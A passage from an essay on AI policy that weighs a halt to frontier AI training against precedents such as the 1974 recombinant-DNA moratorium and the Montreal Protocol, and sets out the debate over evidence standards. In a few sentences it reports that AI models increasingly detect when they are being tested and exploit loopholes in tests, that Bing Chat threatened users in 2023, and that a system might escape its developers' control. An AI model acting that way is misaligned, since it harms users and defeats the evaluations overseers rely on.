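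Experts seem to agree more about how serious the problem is than about how to solve it. Koonin points out that two other Hoover papers share his view that the matter is urgent. In one, the historian Niall Ferguson wants the United States and China to negotiate AI arms control. In the other, Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and their colleagues propose that a coalition of countries build defences against dangerous AI. Koonin wants more transparency and resilience. In 1987, by contrast, governments argued about how far and how fast to cut CFCs, but nobody doubted that emitting less would help.

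### Is there a remedy?

A biologist who put off an experiment removed its hazard completely, and a factory that stopped making CFCs stopped adding to the damage. An AI company can likewise prevent any harm from a new model by not training it. In this sense, people already have a remedy that they can use without understanding how AI models work.

However, a halt to large training runs would accomplish less than stopping did in the other two cases, because it would slow progress without stopping it. People would keep the models they already have and could make them more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computation before it answers.

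Most people who want a halt also want it to end someday. Ending it safely would require knowing how to make a very capable system reliable, and nobody knows that yet. In a 2024 statement quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a group of experts said that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control such systems. Two years later Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* that the gap between AI's progress and effective safeguards "remains a critical challenge".

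The lack of knowledge affects even treaty proposals. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. They use limits on computing as a stand-in because the field's understanding of AI safety is "underdeveloped".

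Frontier AI differs most clearly from recombinant DNA in containment. The NIH could set a numerical survival limit for weakened bacteria, and biologists could test it, though imperfectly. Bacteria may behave differently outside the laboratory, but not because they recognise when they are being tested. AI developers' tests are also imperfect, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests.

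People disagree about what is missing, partly because they have different remedies in mind. MIRI thinks it is mainly the will to act. It expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, and argues that governments already know from nuclear treaties how to stop dangerous technologies from spreading. If they fail to use that knowledge, a disaster would be an adoption failure, like the deaths from asbestos after its dangers were known. MIRI accepts that nobody knows how to build superhuman AI safely, and sees this as the reason to stop developing it.

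Others emphasise the missing knowledge and want to acquire it while development continues. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes to address some risks now and postpone others until there is more evidence about the relevant abilities. According to the paper, researchers should be able to foresee the postponed risks before they cause harm, provided that safety research speeds up as well. If that is wrong, the resulting disaster would be due to a knowledge gap, since nobody would have had a method for preventing it.

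MIRI has the stronger argument on one point, that not knowing how to make something safe is no reason to make it. The biologists of 1974 deferred experiments partly because they did not yet trust their containment. DeepMind's approach also depends on warnings arriving in time. A danger that appears suddenly when AI reaches some level of ability could surprise researchers, as the ozone hole surprised atmospheric scientists.

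But a halt needs a way to end. The 1974 letter called for one until scientists had better evaluated the hazard or developed adequate containment. MIRI's draft provides for a review every three years and allows officials to test new models, but its summary does not say what researchers would have to show before governments could permit superintelligence. Without such a test, a temporary restriction may become permanent. In the earlier example, the probability of harm needed to justify a restriction was about seven times as high if nobody could lift it. MIRI thinks catastrophe is likely enough to meet even that threshold, but someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent might support a halt only if it had clear conditions for ending.

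How much researchers would learn during a halt depends on what they can study. In 2023, Amodei argued against a pause on the grounds that the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. That objection is much less convincing now, because the models of 2026 can act on their own for long periods and have misbehaved in ways that researchers can examine. Some problems may still appear only in more capable systems. The biologists could test recombinant bacteria on mice, but AI researchers have no equally safe way to test a system that might escape their control.

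### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Several prominent people prefer to wait before imposing strict rules on AI. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from very advanced AI mean little, because nobody has past data to check them against. The investor Martin Casado first wants to know how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

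The most careful version comes from Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who ask for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal". Weaker evidence would be enough for measures that governments can easily reverse, unlike the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. Google DeepMind's authors share some of this concern, because they think precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to do harm. But they also say that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when severe harm is possible.

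In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect these statements and reply that too high a standard of evidence can delay action indefinitely. They point out that companies asked for more evidence in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They also note that five members of Bommasani's group had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the group's article did not disclose them.

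The resemblance to tobacco proves little by itself, because people can ask for more evidence in good faith, and those who doubted the danger of recombinant DNA turned out to be right. Casper and colleagues have a better argument, which is that waiting may not produce the evidence. Companies decide what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never released a public report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites earlier work describing how AI companies control the data and computing that researchers need and also fund academic research. A good record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986.

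Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that bring out evidence, and list fifteen aims for them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that evidence should include simulations, attempts to make models misbehave and the history of other technologies, as well as harms already observed. Bommasani's group also supports testing and incident reports, so the two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests.

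They have not settled what evidence would justify stopping. Unless people who want to wait say in advance what evidence would persuade them, they can always ask for more, as DuPont did for years after its conditional promise of 1975. People who want a halt should likewise say what evidence would persuade them to end it.

### Precedent or poor comparison?

Scher uses the Montreal Protocol as a precedent in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, alongside treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Governments have done things similar to what he proposes, but he warns his audience not to conclude that a treaty on AI would be routine.

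Koonin prefers the comparison with climate treaties, which governments have signed and then failed to honour when the costs became clear. He is right that AI, like fossil fuels, is useful almost everywhere. But three companies dominate the supply of advanced AI chips, and no similarly small group dominates the supply of fossil fuels. Each comparison partly fits, and which fits better will depend largely on whether frontier AI continues to need enormous data centres.

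Other critics object to using Asilomar as a model for who should decide. *Taking responsibility*, an article for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, argues that scientific self-regulation may win public acceptance for a while but has eventually produced distrust. *Getting democracy wrong* uses the history of biotechnology to criticise the 2017 Asilomar AI principles, and points to their many wealthy and powerful signatories. These objections would apply even if AI were exactly as dangerous as recombinant DNA seemed in 1974.

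Vermeer thinks the governance of genetic engineering might suit AI that is cheap to develop but still dangerous. The field's later history is less encouraging, because in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, despite official rules and public warnings from other scientists. Some researchers had known about his work and not stopped him.

Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* treats Asilomar as a useful precedent but notes that most of the biologists worked at universities, while most AI developers work for private companies. The biologists' need to publish discouraged secret experiments, but an AI company can profit from a model without disclosing its training methods, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Even a short halt among AI companies would therefore probably need inspectors.
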